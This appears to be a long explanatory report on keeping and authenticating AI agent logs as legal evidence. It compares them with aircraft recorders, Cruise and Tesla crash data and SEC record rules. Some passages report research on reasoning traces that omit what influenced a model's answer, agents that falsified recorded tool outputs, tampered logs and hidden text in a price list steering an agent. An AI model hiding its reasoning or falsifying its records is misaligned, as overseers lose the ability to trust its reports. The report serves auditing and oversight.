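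*TrajAudit* checks its labels with a related test, in which annotators replaced the supposedly decisive step with a corrected one and let the agent continue. If the agent then succeeds, the original step helped cause the failure but may not have been the only cause. In the hinge case, a clearer order form might have prevented the error just as well as supplying the missing words. The manufacturer and the ordering vendor could therefore each run such an experiment in good faith and blame the other.

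Whether a 12% error rate amounts to a defect depends on the harm and on how easily someone could have prevented it. The 43,200 surplus hinges cost €86,400, so the expected loss each time the agent handles this input is about €10,400, though the uncertainty in the rate means it could be anywhere from €6,000 to €17,000. A rule that a person must confirm any order above €20,000 would have stopped the purchase and taken a few minutes. This is a strong argument that someone was careless, though that may be the manufacturer that left out the rule more than the model's developer.

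The 12% error rate also applies only to this input. If one price list in 50 changes the unit in this way and the agent handles all others correctly, the error affects about 0.24% of orders. The developer would probably cite the 0.24%, and the manufacturer would cite the 12%. Both figures are accurate, and a court needs the logs of the agent's ordinary orders to decide how much weight to give each. Those logs would therefore be worth keeping even though they record no errors.

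### What reasoning traces leave out

Such experiments are useful even when a reasoning trace is available, because the trace can omit what influenced the model's answer. Anthropic's 2025 study *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* gave models the same multiple-choice questions with and without a hint about the answer, and checked whether a model that switched to the hinted answer acknowledged the hint in its trace. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it 25% of the time and DeepSeek's R1 39% of the time.

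Those models are old, and the artificial hints may exaggerate the problem. But *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) also finds misleading traces on ordinary prompts. One way to detect such traces is to ask two questions that cannot have the same answer, such as whether one city is larger than another and then the reverse. A model that answers yes to both and gives different reasoning for each has probably not written down what determined its answers. Models trained to reason at length did better in this study, though not perfectly.

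*Lie to Me* (2026) reviews the research since then. In one experiment, three reasoning models were substantially more faithful than comparable ordinary models, but the researchers tested only one type of hint. Other work suggests that a trace can look faithful and still omit key factors, and that model families differ widely in this respect. METR argued in 2025 that traces are much more informative when a task is too complex for a model to solve without writing out the steps. Dividing 4,800 hinges by ten is not that complex, so a model could easily get the quantity wrong without mentioning boxes in its trace.

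The effect on an investigation is easy to calculate. Suppose an investigator thinks there is a 50% chance that hidden text in the price list influenced the agent, and the trace doesn't mention any such text. If models acknowledge such influences 25% of the time and never mention one that had no effect, the probability falls only to

(0.5 × 0.75) / (0.5 × 0.75 + 0.5) ≈ 43%.

It would fall to 9% with a model that acknowledges influences 90% of the time. The absence of an influence from a trace is therefore weak evidence unless someone has measured how often that model leaves things out. A specific statement such as "480 boxes" is more useful, because the model must have had enough information to work out the right quantity.

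Anthropic's researchers knew that the hints had worked because they had also run the questions without them. An investigator can test the price list the same way, by removing the hidden text and rerunning the call. This requires the original input and access to the model, but it doesn't require trusting the trace. The trace is therefore most useful to an investigator who can't rerun the model, as in the Hugging Face case, where OpenAI had made the main model inaccessible.

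Operators often receive less than the full trace. OpenAI and Anthropic, for example, have given API customers summaries of some models' reasoning instead of the original text. A summary may keep the general plan but omit a figure that matters. The model's final answer is not a good substitute either. *Lie to Me* cites evidence that internal reasoning may be more faithful than visible output, and *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examines how the two diverge in open-weight models.

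The manufacturer should save the summary, label it as a summary, and ask the developer to preserve the original before the usual 30 days are up. If only the summary survives and it does not mention boxes, nobody can tell whether the model overlooked the unit or the summary left it out.

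## Showing that a log is authentic and complete

An operator that relies on an agent's log in court has to show that the file is genuine and that nobody has changed it. Standard forensic methods can establish both at little cost. Showing that the log includes everything the agent did is much harder, because the software that runs the agent usually writes the log as well. The best evidence of completeness is a second record that the operator's code did not write.

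### Custody, from the server to the court

The international standard ISO/IEC 27037 (2012) and a 2006 guide to forensic techniques from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) describe how to secure digital evidence. The table applies the main steps to the morning after the hinge order.

| Step | What the manufacturer does |
|---|---|
| Identify | Lists the records and who holds them, and marks those likely to disappear first |
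| Collect | Pauses the agent, suspends deletion and limits access to the logs |
| Copy | Exports the session, system prompt and memory files in their original format through a read-only account, then makes a separate working copy |
| Hash | Calculates a hash of each exported file and gives the values to someone else, such as its lawyer |
| Document | Writes down who held each file, when, where and why, and any change they could not avoid |

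NIST's guide tells investigators to weigh each record's likely value, how soon it may be lost and how much effort it takes to copy. Here the agent's notes come first, because its next run may overwrite them. The developer's copy of the prompts, which usually expires after 30 days, comes next, and the emails can be copied last.

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short code. The most common one, SHA-256, produces 64 characters, and changing a single digit in the file produces a different code. Nobody knows a practical way to create two different files with the same SHA-256 hash. If the engineer hashes the export at 09:40 and the supplier's expert gets the same result a year later, the file has not changed, but the hash doesn't show what happened to the log before 09:40. The engineer can still delete columns from a working copy to make it readable, as long as they keep the original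 export and its hash.

Examiners developed these methods for computers they could seize. They copy every bit of the disk through a device that prevents writing to it. A cloud vendor won't hand over a disk that also holds other customers' data, so the manufacturer gets only what the vendor's export function returns. The engineer should therefore save the export request too, including the account, search terms, time range and time zone, and ask the vendor to confirm in writing how its system produced the exported file.

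In June 2026 Microsoft announced an investigation playbook for Copilot and its Azure AI services. Under the playbook, investigators first establish who used which AI service and when. They then look at the files and data it reached before interpreting alerts, such as a suspected prompt injection. For agents, they also check the agent's configuration and permissions. Microsoft describes its data as "metadata-first", so investigators would still need a transcript to see what text the model received.

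An agent may also have permission to write to its own log, for instance if the scaffolding saves the log using the agent's own account. Agents in the Hugging Face case falsified some of their recorded tool outputs, so the operator should give the logging software a separate account and store the log where neither the agent nor the software can alter it. *AGENTOPS05-BP03 Implement structured logging and comprehensive audit trails*, from Amazon's cloud business AWS, recommends write-once storage for logs kept for compliance. In the mode it recommends, even an administrator cannot delete a file before a set date.

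The same guidance recommends removing personal data before storing the log. This protects privacy, but investigators can never recover the removed text. The suggested fields include the type of operation, the reason for the decision and the outcome, but not the model's full input.

### Three chained entries

Write-once storage prevents changes, whereas a hash chain reveals them. *NovaFabric* (2026) traces the idea to work by Haber and Stornetta on time-stamping documents. Each entry's hash covers both the entry and the hash before it:

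h(i) = H(h(i−1), entry(i)).

SHA-256 takes too long to calculate by hand, so the example below uses a toy function. It multiplies the previous hash by 31, adds the number in the new entry, divides by 997 and keeps the remainder. The starting value is 1.

| Entry | Calculation | Hash (remainder) |
|---|---|---|
| Contract price changed to €20 | 31 × 1 + 20 = 51 | 51 |
| Order placed for 4,800 units | 31 × 51 + 4,800 = 6,381 | 399 |
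| Confirmation received for €96,000 | 31 × 399 + 96,000 = 108,369 | 693 |

Suppose someone later changes 4,800 to 480 to make the agent look careful. The hash of the altered entry is now 67, which does not match the stored 399. If the person also replaces 399 with 67, the hash of the confirmation becomes 371 instead of 693. To hide the change, they have to recalculate every later hash up to the end of the log. The chain is then consistent, and only someone outside the company who already holds 693 can tell that it is not the original.

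The toy function would not stop a forger, because an order for 812 units also gives 399. With SHA-256, finding such a substitute is not feasible.

A chain is weakest at its last entry, because no later entry depends on it. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) describes a test that altered and deleted entries at ten positions in a log of 10,000 events. A plain chain revealed the tampering at every position except the final entry. It also failed to reveal a fork, in which the operator keeps two versions of the log and shows each to a different person.

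Their full system closes both gaps. It takes the hashes of every 100 events and combines them in pairs, then in pairs of pairs, until a single value remains. This structure is called a Merkle tree. The system then publishes the final value on a blockchain, a public ledger that the operator cannot rewrite. The manufacturer could prove that one entry belonged to a batch by revealing that entry and about seven hashes, without disclosing the other 99 entries.

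Most of the tests used artificial workloads, but they suggest that cost is not a serious objection.

| | Plain logging | Full system |
|---|---|---|
| Median time to record an event | 20 microseconds | 48 microseconds |
| Storage per event | 272 bytes | 512 bytes |
| Publishing the hashes of 100,000 events | – | $2.30 on a low-cost network; $6,885 on Ethereum itself |

On the cheaper network, a night with 300 events would cost less than a cent. *AuditWeave* (2026) reports similar speeds for another system, which chained about 44,600 events per second on one processor core. Most operators don't need a blockchain. Bindschaedler and colleagues note that a time-stamping service may be simpler if both parties have already agreed on one, and the manufacturer could get much of the benefit by emailing the night's last hash to its auditor.

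A chain also doesn't force the operator to keep personal data forever. *aiAuthZ* (2026) describes a system that erases the encrypted contents of old entries but keeps their hashes, so the chain still verifies. An auditor can then confirm that nobody removed an entry, but this is little help to an investigator who needs to read what the entry said.

### What a valid chain can hide

A chain protects only what the software wrote. If the scaffolding never records one of the model's replies, the chain shows no gap. The chain also preserves false entries, such as a record of 480 units when the scaffolding ordered 4,800.

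In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested a coding agent whose scaffolding added a hash chain to its own log. They made it falsify the logs of 28 runs, leaving out a reply from the model in 14 and inventing a sentence in the other 14. The chain verified every time. They also examined 16 agent frameworks and found none that keeps a record an outsider can check without trusting the software that runs the agent.

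Logs can be incomplete by accident. SWE-agent, a widely used coding agent, accepts only one tool call at a time. In one run, the model sent three at once. The software rejected the reply and asked for a single call, but recorded neither the reply nor the rejection. Logs from 19 of 28 SWE-agent runs with one model lacked tool calls for this or a similar reason. Dai and colleagues found that 33 of 365 unaltered logs from five agents would mislead a reader, and nearly all 33 came from SWE-agent.

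Reading a log carefully is not enough to show that it is unaltered. Dai and colleagues made one change to each of 115 logs and asked people and language models whether anyone had altered the log.

| Reader | Altered logs flagged | Original logs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 42% |
| Majority of three people | 37% | 10% |

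Gemini's 85% detection rate came with many false alarms. If one log in ten had been altered, only about 18% of the logs it flagged would actually have been altered. Newer models may do better, but a skilful omission leaves no trace in the log.

### A second record

Dai and colleagues got much better results by comparing two records. A separate process stored every message between the scaffolding and the model and noted every program the agent started. Software then compared this record with the agent's log, treating anything found only in the outside record as an omission and anything found only in the log as an invention or alteration. The researchers fixed all the rules in advance and tested the method on runs with a model they had not used before. It found 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered logs. The outside record needed to be only slightly larger than the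 logs, but theirs took up 2.78 times as much space.

In those runs, the model provider's stored copies of all 708 calls matched the outside record exactly. The furniture manufacturer therefore has a reason to ask for the provider's copy even if it has logged every prompt itself, because a matching copy from another company is strong evidence that the manufacturer's log is genuine. It has to ask before the provider's copy expires.

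The developer's copy cannot reveal every false entry in a log. In another test, the scaffolding reported to the model that a failed software test had passed, so the false result appeared in both the log and the record of the model's messages. The outside record of programs still showed the failure because it included each program's exit code. For the hinge order, the database vendor's and ordering vendor's records could provide the same kind of check.

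Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, describes a hypothetical case in which an agent's signed and chained log lists three external emails, but the company's mail gateway delivered four. The agent may have sent the fourth outside its logged path, the log may have lost the entry, or a person may have sent it from the same account. Zhao argues that an auditor should call the matter undecidable and name the record that would settle it.

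The paper also proves, under stated assumptions, that refuting a claim about an agent is easier than supporting it. Suppose the manufacturer tells the court that a person approved every order above €20,000. The supplier can refute this with one such order and a complete approval log that has no matching entry. To support the claim, the manufacturer has to match every such order in the vendor's records with an approval and show that the agent could not have bought anything elsewhere.

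### Whose name is on the entry

The fourth email was ambiguous partly because the agent and a person could use the same account. According to NIST's *Back to the Future*, each agent needs its own identifier and credentials, tied to the person or system that operates it. Running agents under a user's account undermines non-repudiation, the ability to prove who did something even if they deny it. NIST also warns that people who receive too many approval requests start clicking "allow" without reading them, so an approval entry proves that someone clicked, but not that the purchasing manager noticed the word "box".

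Standards are still at an early stage. In a February 2026 NIST concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues asked how agents could log their actions verifiably and how to link those actions to a person's authorization. The paper drew more than 600 responses, according to Identiverse's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*. The NCCoE's project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, still invites comments and has no finished guide.

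The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet, has gone a little further. By September 2026, one of its working groups had adopted *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026), a draft whose authors include engineers from OpenAI and Amazon. Under the new version, which Zhao examined, a click in an agent's own interface does not by itself authorize an action, and audit records must reveal tampering. But the minimum fields cover the requested action without the details that determine its effect. The manufacturer could meet this minimum with an entry that showed the agent placed an order but left out the quantity.

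Other drafts propose log formats. *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) describes a hash-chained format with optional signatures, and *Verifiable Agent Conversation Records* (Birkholz, Heldt and Steele, 2026) describes a format for an agent's conversations. Anyone can submit such a draft, and none creates a legal duty. The standards most relevant to the EU's logging rules are ISO/IEC 24970, which reached its final-draft stage in August 2026, and the European draft prEN 18229-1, which was awaiting approval in late September.

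### Getting a log admitted in an American court

To authenticate a log under Rule 901 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, the party offering it needs only enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find that the log is what the party says it is. Rule 901(b)(9) gives one way to do this, which is to describe the system that produced the log and show that the system gives accurate results.

Since 2017, a qualified person has usually been able to submit a written certificate instead of testifying live. Rule 902(13) covers records that an electronic system generates, and Rule 902(14) covers copies of electronic data, which experts normally verify by comparing hashes. The manufacturer's engineer could certify how the scaffolding produces its log, and a technician could certify that the exhibit has the same hash as the morning's export. The manufacturer must give the supplier notice and a fair chance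 to challenge both certificates.

Furman (2026), in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*, points out that the other side can still object that a certified log's information is unreliable. SWE-agent's incomplete logs would probably pass as authentic, because they are what the software wrote. The supplier would have to challenge their completeness instead, and would need a second record to do so effectively.

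Hearsay is an out-of-court statement that a party offers to prove that what it says is true. The rule against hearsay covers statements by people, so courts generally don't apply it to a timestamp or other output that a machine generates by itself. Furman's committee thinks the rule probably doesn't apply to AI output either, because the remedy for hearsay is cross-examination and nobody can cross-examine an AI process.

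An agent's log mixes machine output with human statements, so a judge may have to consider its entries separately. The supplier can use the purchasing manager's instruction against the manufacturer, because the hearsay rule does not exclude employees' statements about their work when they are used against their employer. The rule also should not exclude the agent's email accepting the new price, because the email matters for its legal effect, whether or not anything in it is true. A later message in which the agent explains that it misread the unit would be the hardest entry to classify, because it resembles a confession but no person made it. A better objection than hearsay is that such explanations are unreliable.

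Proposed Rule 707 would cover AI output that would count as expert testimony if a person gave it. The party offering the output would have to show that it rests on sufficient data and reliable methods. The rule would apply to an AI-written report that names the scaffolding as the cause of the hinge order, but probably not to the log itself. Under the draft's official note, judges would usually consider which records the AI system keeps and deletes, and whether anyone can reproduce or audit its output, so experts who analyse logs with AI have another reason to save their prompts.

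The committee decided in May 2026 not to advance the rule yet. Its revised draft would normally require an expert to explain how the system works, but would allow other proof, such as convincing validation tests, in exceptional cases. LexVisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026) reports that the American Bar Association considers the rule redundant because existing rules cover sophisticated computer analysis. The American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association told the committee that parties are already using AI evidence without experts, especially in criminal cases. Their argument seems stronger, since the existing rule on experts does not clearly apply when no expert testifies.

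The committee scheduled a symposium on the draft for October 2026, according to LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration*. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated in May that any version was more than three years from taking effect.

The committee is also holding a draft Rule 901(c) in reserve for deepfakes. A party alleging an AI-made forgery would first have to produce evidence of it, and the other side would then have to show that the item is more likely than not authentic. The draft's definition includes text, so the rule could apply to a log fabricated with a language model. A manufacturer that sent the night's last hash to its auditor would have a good answer to such a challenge.

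### The Horizon cases

English criminal law makes it even easier to rely on computer evidence, because courts presume that a computer was working correctly unless there is evidence that it was not. Until 2000, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 instead required prosecutors to show that the computer had been working properly. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform, recommended repealing that section in 1997. According to the Law Gazette, one concern was that prosecutions might fail merely because the evidence did not meet the rule's technical requirements.

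The Post Office ran its branch accounts on Horizon, a system supplied by Fujitsu. When Horizon showed a shortfall, the Post Office often blamed the subpostmaster who ran the branch. Between 1999 and 2015, courts used Horizon's data to convict more than 900 subpostmasters of theft, fraud and false accounting, by the Law Gazette's count.

A defendant needed evidence of faults in Horizon to rebut the presumption, but the Post Office and Fujitsu held the records of those faults. Earlier challenges failed for this reason, and the problems were exposed only when a large group of subpostmasters sued together, according to *The legal rule that computers are presumed to be operating correctly* (Bentham's Gaze). In that lawsuit, the Post Office resisted disclosing Fujitsu's log of known errors, arguing among other things that Fujitsu controlled it. The judge ruled in December 2019 that Horizon had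 contained serious bugs and that Fujitsu staff could change branch accounts remotely, which the Post Office had denied for years.

Hashing the branch accounts would not have prevented these convictions, because exact copies of Horizon's records would reproduce any errors already in them. Defendants needed the error log and a record of remote changes. In 2021 the Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in one judgment, which strongly criticised the Post Office's failures to investigate and disclose. Parliament quashed hundreds more by statute in 2024.

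Reform of the presumption has been slow. Thimbleby's *Law reform driven by understanding computers* notes that the Ministry of Justice asked for views on computer evidence in January 2025. A public inquiry published the first volume of its final report that July. Solicitors Journal's *Reimagining access to justice in a digital age* later described the presumption as still in force and called for urgent change.

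Without the presumption, a routine case involving a text message might require an engineer's testimony. One compromise would keep it for ordinary messages and drop it for results that software calculates. But abolishing the presumption would not stop a party from hiding known faults, so any reform should also require the party relying on a system to disclose its error records.

The same problem could arise with an agent. Suppose English prosecutors charge the purchasing manager over false customs declarations, and the log contains an instruction under her name that she denies giving. If the court presumes that the scaffolding worked correctly, she needs evidence that it sometimes attributes text to the wrong user, and that evidence may exist only in her employer's fault reports.

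## Record-keeping rules for aircraft, vehicles and securities firms

American airlines and securities firms must create and keep specific records even when nobody expects a lawsuit. Makers of automated cars have a narrower duty to report crashes. In two prominent cases, a company had more information in its own data than it had given regulators or claimants. The rules for airlines and securities firms have worked better, but they cover a known group of companies with fairly uniform equipment or business, whereas AI agent operators are not a known group and their systems and businesses are less uniform.

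### What an aircraft must record

An airliner carries two recorders. One, the flight data recorder, stores measurements. The US rule *Digital flight data recorders for transport category airplanes* (eCFR) lists 91 of them, including the time, altitude, airspeed, the pilots' control movements, the positions of the control surfaces and the status of the autopilot. The number required depends on the aircraft's model and date of manufacture. The recorder must run from the start of the takeoff roll to the end of the landing roll and hold 25 hours of data.

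The cockpit voice recorder captures conversations, radio traffic and background noise. According to the US Federal Aviation Administration's *25-Hour Cockpit Voice Recorder (CVR) Requirement, New Aircraft Production* (2026), these sounds help investigators work out engine speed and the timing of events, and the pilots' words show what they knew and intended.

The list of measurements grew partly because investigations had failed. The FAA's *Revisions to Digital Flight Data Recorder Rules* (1997) followed two Boeing 737 crashes in which the recorders stored too little about the aircraft's motion and control surfaces for investigators to find a cause. They traced both crashes to the rudder only after years of further work.

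Manufacturers objected to parts of the new list. Embraer argued that, on aircraft with mechanical controls, recording either the pilot's input or the movement of the control surface should be enough. The FAA insisted on both, because deriving one value from other data can involve too many variables for investigators to establish a cause. The same reasoning supports saving an AI agent's inputs as well as its actions.

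### What the operator must leave alone

An airline must preserve evidence after an accident whether or not it foresees a claim. The eCFR's *Notification and Reporting of Aircraft Accidents or Incidents and Overdue Aircraft* requires the operator to notify the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) immediately of any accident and of listed serious incidents. Some of these incidents, such as landing on the wrong runway, must be reported even if nobody is hurt and nothing is damaged.

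Section 830.10 requires the operator to preserve, as far as possible, the wreckage, the recordings and all records about the aircraft's operation and maintenance until the NTSB takes custody or releases them. People may move wreckage only to rescue someone, prevent further damage or protect the public, and they should sketch or photograph it first if they can. The operator must also keep its internal memos about the event until the NTSB allows it to discard them.

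An equivalent rule would let the furniture manufacturer stop its purchasing agent immediately, but would require the company to copy the agent's state before changing it. The EU's AI Act is less strict than that.

The NTSB is independent of the FAA. It determines the probable cause of an accident and recommends changes, but it can't make safety rules. This separation is valuable when the regulator's own failings contributed to an accident. In its report on Alaska Airlines flight 1282, the NTSB named the FAA's ineffective oversight of Boeing as a contributing factor.

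### The lost recording of flight 1282

On January 5, 2024, a panel called a door plug blew out of a nearly new Boeing 737-9 as it climbed away from Portland, Oregon. Eight people suffered minor injuries, and the crew landed safely. According to the NTSB's *In-Flight Separation of Left Mid Exit Door Plug, Alaska Airlines Flight 1282* (2025), the voice recorder was undamaged, but it held only about two hours of sound and kept running on the ground, so the recovered audio began about 80 minutes after the blowout.

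Under the airline's manual, pilots were supposed to cut the recorder's power after an accident by pulling a circuit breaker, but they did not. The plug came off at about 17:12, so someone had to pull the breaker by about 19:12 to save the sound of that moment. The airline had more than an hour and a half after landing to do this, but maintenance staff arrived too late.

Despite the loss, the NTSB found the main cause, which was four missing bolts. Marks on the metal and a photograph from Boeing's factory helped establish this, and the flight data recorder had preserved the whole flight. But investigators could not determine why the captain and a flight attendant couldn't reach each other over the interphone. The answer might have led to a change in equipment, procedures or training.

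Boeing workers also never created the removal record that company procedures required when they opened the plug. That record would have triggered an inspection after they closed it. None of the employees said they knew who had opened the plug. Boeing had known for at least ten years that workers had trouble complying with the procedure. A longer retention period would not have helped, because there was no record to retain. A company that requires an agent to log its approvals should therefore check regularly that the entries exist.

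The NTSB lists 22 investigations since 2018 in which overwritten voice recordings hampered investigators. Ten concerned runway incursions, in which an aircraft, vehicle or person is on a runway when it should not be. After such a near miss, the aircraft often keeps flying, and the recorder overwrites the evidence before anyone reports the event. An AI agent that keeps working after an unnoticed error can overwrite its logs in the same way.

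In 2002 the NTSB asked the FAA to require operators to switch off voice recorders after reportable events. The FAA issued a notice in 2003 that only advised them to do so, and this did not solve the problem. After flight 1282, Alaska Airlines made dispatchers and maintenance controllers, as well as pilots, responsible for the recording. NTSB's *In-flight structural failure, Alaska Airlines flight 1282* again recommends that the FAA require procedures for preserving recordings. AIN's *FAA Safety Alert Recommends Aircraft Operators Save CVR Recordings* (2026) reported in July that the FAA had instead issued another recommendation to operators.

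### The move to 25 hours

Longer recordings make it less urgent for someone to act after an incident. Europe has required 25-hour cockpit voice recorders on large new aircraft since 2021. Congress adopted the requirement for American airliners in May 2024, and the FAA extended it to smaller aircraft in February 2026. These dates come from the FAA's August 2026 notice, *Requirements for Aircraft to be Equipped with 25-Hour Cockpit Voice Recorders (CVR)*.

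| Aircraft that must carry a voice recorder | 25 hours required |
|---|---|
| New airliners, including types with 30 or more seats | If built on or after May 16, 2025 |
| Other new aircraft of at least 27,000 kg with 29 or fewer seats | If built on or after February 2, 2027 |
| New lighter aircraft outside airline service | If built on or after February 2, 2029 |
| Existing airliners, including types with 30 or more seats | By May 16, 2030 |

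The aircraft from flight 1282 falls under the last deadline. Until then, airlines can still lose recordings in the same way.

The FAA estimates that a 25-hour recorder costs at most $5,209 more than a two-hour one when a manufacturer fits it to a new aircraft. Replacing the recorder on an existing aircraft costs around $25,000 or more, or about $582 million for the 23,273 aircraft in its estimate. The benefits are harder to measure. The FAA expects better investigations to reduce the risk of accidents, but it dropped time savings from its analysis because they were too uncertain.

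Twenty-five hours of recording is enough for most crashes because people know about them immediately. It would be far too little for an AI agent's error that nobody notices for months, such as a wrong price in a contract.

### Limits on using the recordings

Pilots accept microphones in the cockpit partly because the law restricts who can listen. Under section 1154 of title 49 of the U.S. Code, a party to a lawsuit normally cannot obtain a cockpit recording through discovery. The NTSB publishes parts of the transcript. If these are not enough for a fair trial, a judge can examine the rest privately and release more of it. The judge can release the recording itself only if the transcripts are still not enough, and must then limit its use to the case and keep it under seal.

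These limits allow for exceptional cases. In *Government's Motion for Protective Order Regarding Cockpit Voice Recorders*, the U.S. government asked for a protective order so that it could play a jury the recording from Flight 93, one of the aircraft hijacked on September 11, 2001.

Section 1154 also bars the use of any part of an NTSB report in a lawsuit for damages over the accident. The parties have to prove the cause with their own experts, although the NTSB's rules allow them to use its investigators' factual reports. The ban lets the NTSB draw conclusions about safety without deciding who pays, but it also prevents claimants from relying on the best available analysis of the accident.

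The FAA does not use voice recordings to fine pilots or act against their licences, according to eCFR's *Flight data recorders and cockpit voice recorders*. Pilots and their unions still objected to the move to 25 hours because they feared that employers would punish them for remarks on earlier, unrelated flights and that crews would talk less openly. The FAA concluded that the needs of investigators outweighed these concerns, but conceded that it cannot control how an airline uses a recording once the airline has the recorder back.

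### Crash reports for automated cars

In 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) ordered companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving. NHTSA said the timely crash notifications it had received until then were limited and inconsistent across manufacturers. The order covers automated driving systems, which aim to do all the driving under set conditions, and Level 2 assistance, which steers and controls speed while the driver must remain fully engaged. A crash can be reportable if the system was in use at any time in the 30 seconds before it.

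NHTSA has amended the order three times. The 2025 version extended the deadline for the most serious crashes from one day to five, according to Mondaq's *DOT and NHTSA Announce Autonomous Vehicle Framework*. The Department of Transportation treated this version as the one in force in a 2026 filing.

The order requires companies to report what they know but does not require cars to record particular data. NHTSA cautions against comparing companies by their crash counts, because some receive much more data from their cars than others. A company that receives less data may learn of fewer crashes and so report fewer.

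On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a car run by Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company. The Cruise car hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise had detailed data, but it left the most important fact, the dragging, out of both its report to NHTSA the next day and its follow-up report ten days after the crash.

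An engineering firm later used the car's video and sensor data to establish that the software had mistaken the collision for a side impact, which is why the car tried to pull over instead of staying still. California's motor vehicle department said Cruise had first shown it only the footage up to the initial stop, and that the department had learned of the dragging from another agency. Cruise disputed this and said it had played the full video.

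| Authority | Consequence for Cruise |
|---|---|
| California Department of Motor Vehicles, October 2023 | Suspended its driverless permits |
| California Public Utilities Commission, June 2024 | $112,500 penalty |
| NHTSA, September 2024 | $1.5 million penalty and closer supervision |
| Justice Department, November 2024 | $500,000 criminal fine under a deferred prosecution agreement |

In its agreement with the Justice Department, Cruise admitted filing a false report to influence a federal investigation. The payments total about $2.1 million, which is small for a company that had spent billions. Losing the permits hurt Cruise much more, and General Motors stopped funding its robotaxi business in December 2024.

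The case shows the risk of relying on incident reports without access to the records behind them. If the furniture manufacturer had to report the hinge order to a regulator, it could truthfully write that an agent had ordered too many units and leave out that it had disabled the approval step, which the regulator could learn only from the logs.

### The data Tesla said it did not have

*Benavides v. Tesla* concerned a crash in Key Largo, Florida, in April 2019. George McGee was driving a Tesla on Autopilot, the company's driver assistance system, when he dropped his phone and bent down to find it. The car went through a junction and hit a parked vehicle that Naibel Benavides Leon and Dillon Angulo were standing next to, killing Benavides Leon and badly injuring Angulo.

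Within minutes of the crash, the car sent Tesla a package of video and other data and then deleted its own copy. Tesla told the plaintiffs it did not have the package. A researcher they hired found traces of the upload in the data left on the car's computer. Tesla then located the package on its own servers. It denied hiding the data on purpose.

The plaintiffs' experts used the package to argue that Autopilot had detected the parked vehicle and the end of the road but had not warned McGee or braked. Without the data, they would have had much less evidence of what the system had detected. In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami set compensatory damages at about $129 million and found Tesla 33% responsible and McGee responsible for the rest. Tesla's share was about $43 million, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages.

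The plaintiffs also told the jury about Tesla's handling of the data, but jurors do not explain their verdicts, so nobody can say how much that handling contributed to the award. Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026. Tesla had said after the trial that it would appeal, so the award may not be final.

The plaintiffs found the package because they could examine the device that had stored it, and deleted files often leave traces. A supplier suing over a hosted agent has no such device to examine, so if the developer says it no longer has the prompts, the supplier can usually check this only against the operator's logs.

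### What securities firms must keep

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) requires brokerage firms to create certain records under its Rule 17a-3 and to preserve them under Rule 17a-4.

| Record | Minimum period |
|---|---|
| Daily records of trades, ledgers and customer accounts | 6 years |
| Orders, including those the firm never executed | 3 years |
| Communications about the firm's business, including internal ones | 3 years |
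| Founding documents and board minutes | Life of the firm |

The firm must keep the first three types easily accessible for the first two years. A record of an order must include its terms, the time the firm received it and who entered it. If the hinge order had been a customer's order for shares, a broker would have had to record these details, which people investigating the purchasing agent would look for first.

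Since 1997, firms have been able to store these records electronically, at first only if nobody could rewrite or erase them. In 2022 the SEC added the option of using a system with an audit trail that records every change and deletion, when it was made and who made it. The system must be able to recreate the original record. A hash chain alone would not satisfy this requirement, because it cannot restore the old text.

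The rule also covers records that another company stores. That company must undertake in writing to help the SEC access them. Most agent operators have no comparable arrangement with their model developers.

### Penalties for missing messages

Many brokers discussed business on WhatsApp and by personal text message, and their firms did not save the messages. In December 2021 the SEC fined JPMorgan's brokerage arm $125 million for this failure, and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates derivatives, fined JPMorgan a further $75 million. By late 2024 the SEC had charged more than 100 firms and imposed over $2 billion in penalties.

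The SEC needed to show only that the messages concerned the firm's business and that the firm had not kept them. Copies that could prove this often survived on employees' phones and with the recipients. The SEC did not have to prove what the lost messages said or that they would have mattered in any legal case. Federal spoliation law, by contrast, reserves its most severe sanctions for intentional loss.

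Such penalties can outweigh the incentive to keep no logs. In the earlier illustration, keeping logs cost the furniture manufacturer an average of €12,000 per dispute. If an inspector had a 10% chance of discovering that the logs were missing, a fine above €120,000 would make logging the cheaper choice. If the chance were 1%, the fine would have to exceed €1.2 million.

In 2024 SEC commissioners Hester Peirce and Mark Uyeda criticized the campaign, arguing that firms could not achieve perfect compliance and that the agency should reconsider its approach. The objection is reasonable, because even a careful firm cannot see every message on an employee's own phone. It is weaker for an AI agent, because every model call passes through code that the operator or its vendor controls.

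The SEC's inspector general reported in September 2025 that the agency itself had lost nearly a year of text messages from its former chair, Gary Gensler, after an automated policy led staff to wipe his phone. Organizations with a duty to keep records therefore need someone to check their deletion settings, as the New York Times also learned when it lost its ChatExplorer logs.

### How far the rules fit AI agents

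Agents are too varied for a list of required data as detailed as the one for aircraft. Every airliner has an altitude and an airspeed, but an agent that buys hinges and one that screens tenants share few such measurements. Both do have model inputs and outputs, tool calls with their results, and a model version. Rule 17a-4 has survived the change from paper to email and messaging apps because it identifies records by their function, and a logging rule for agents could do the same. A more technical list would quickly become outdated, since an operator may change its model several times in the three years that the FAA gave makers of lighter aircraft to fit a new recorder.

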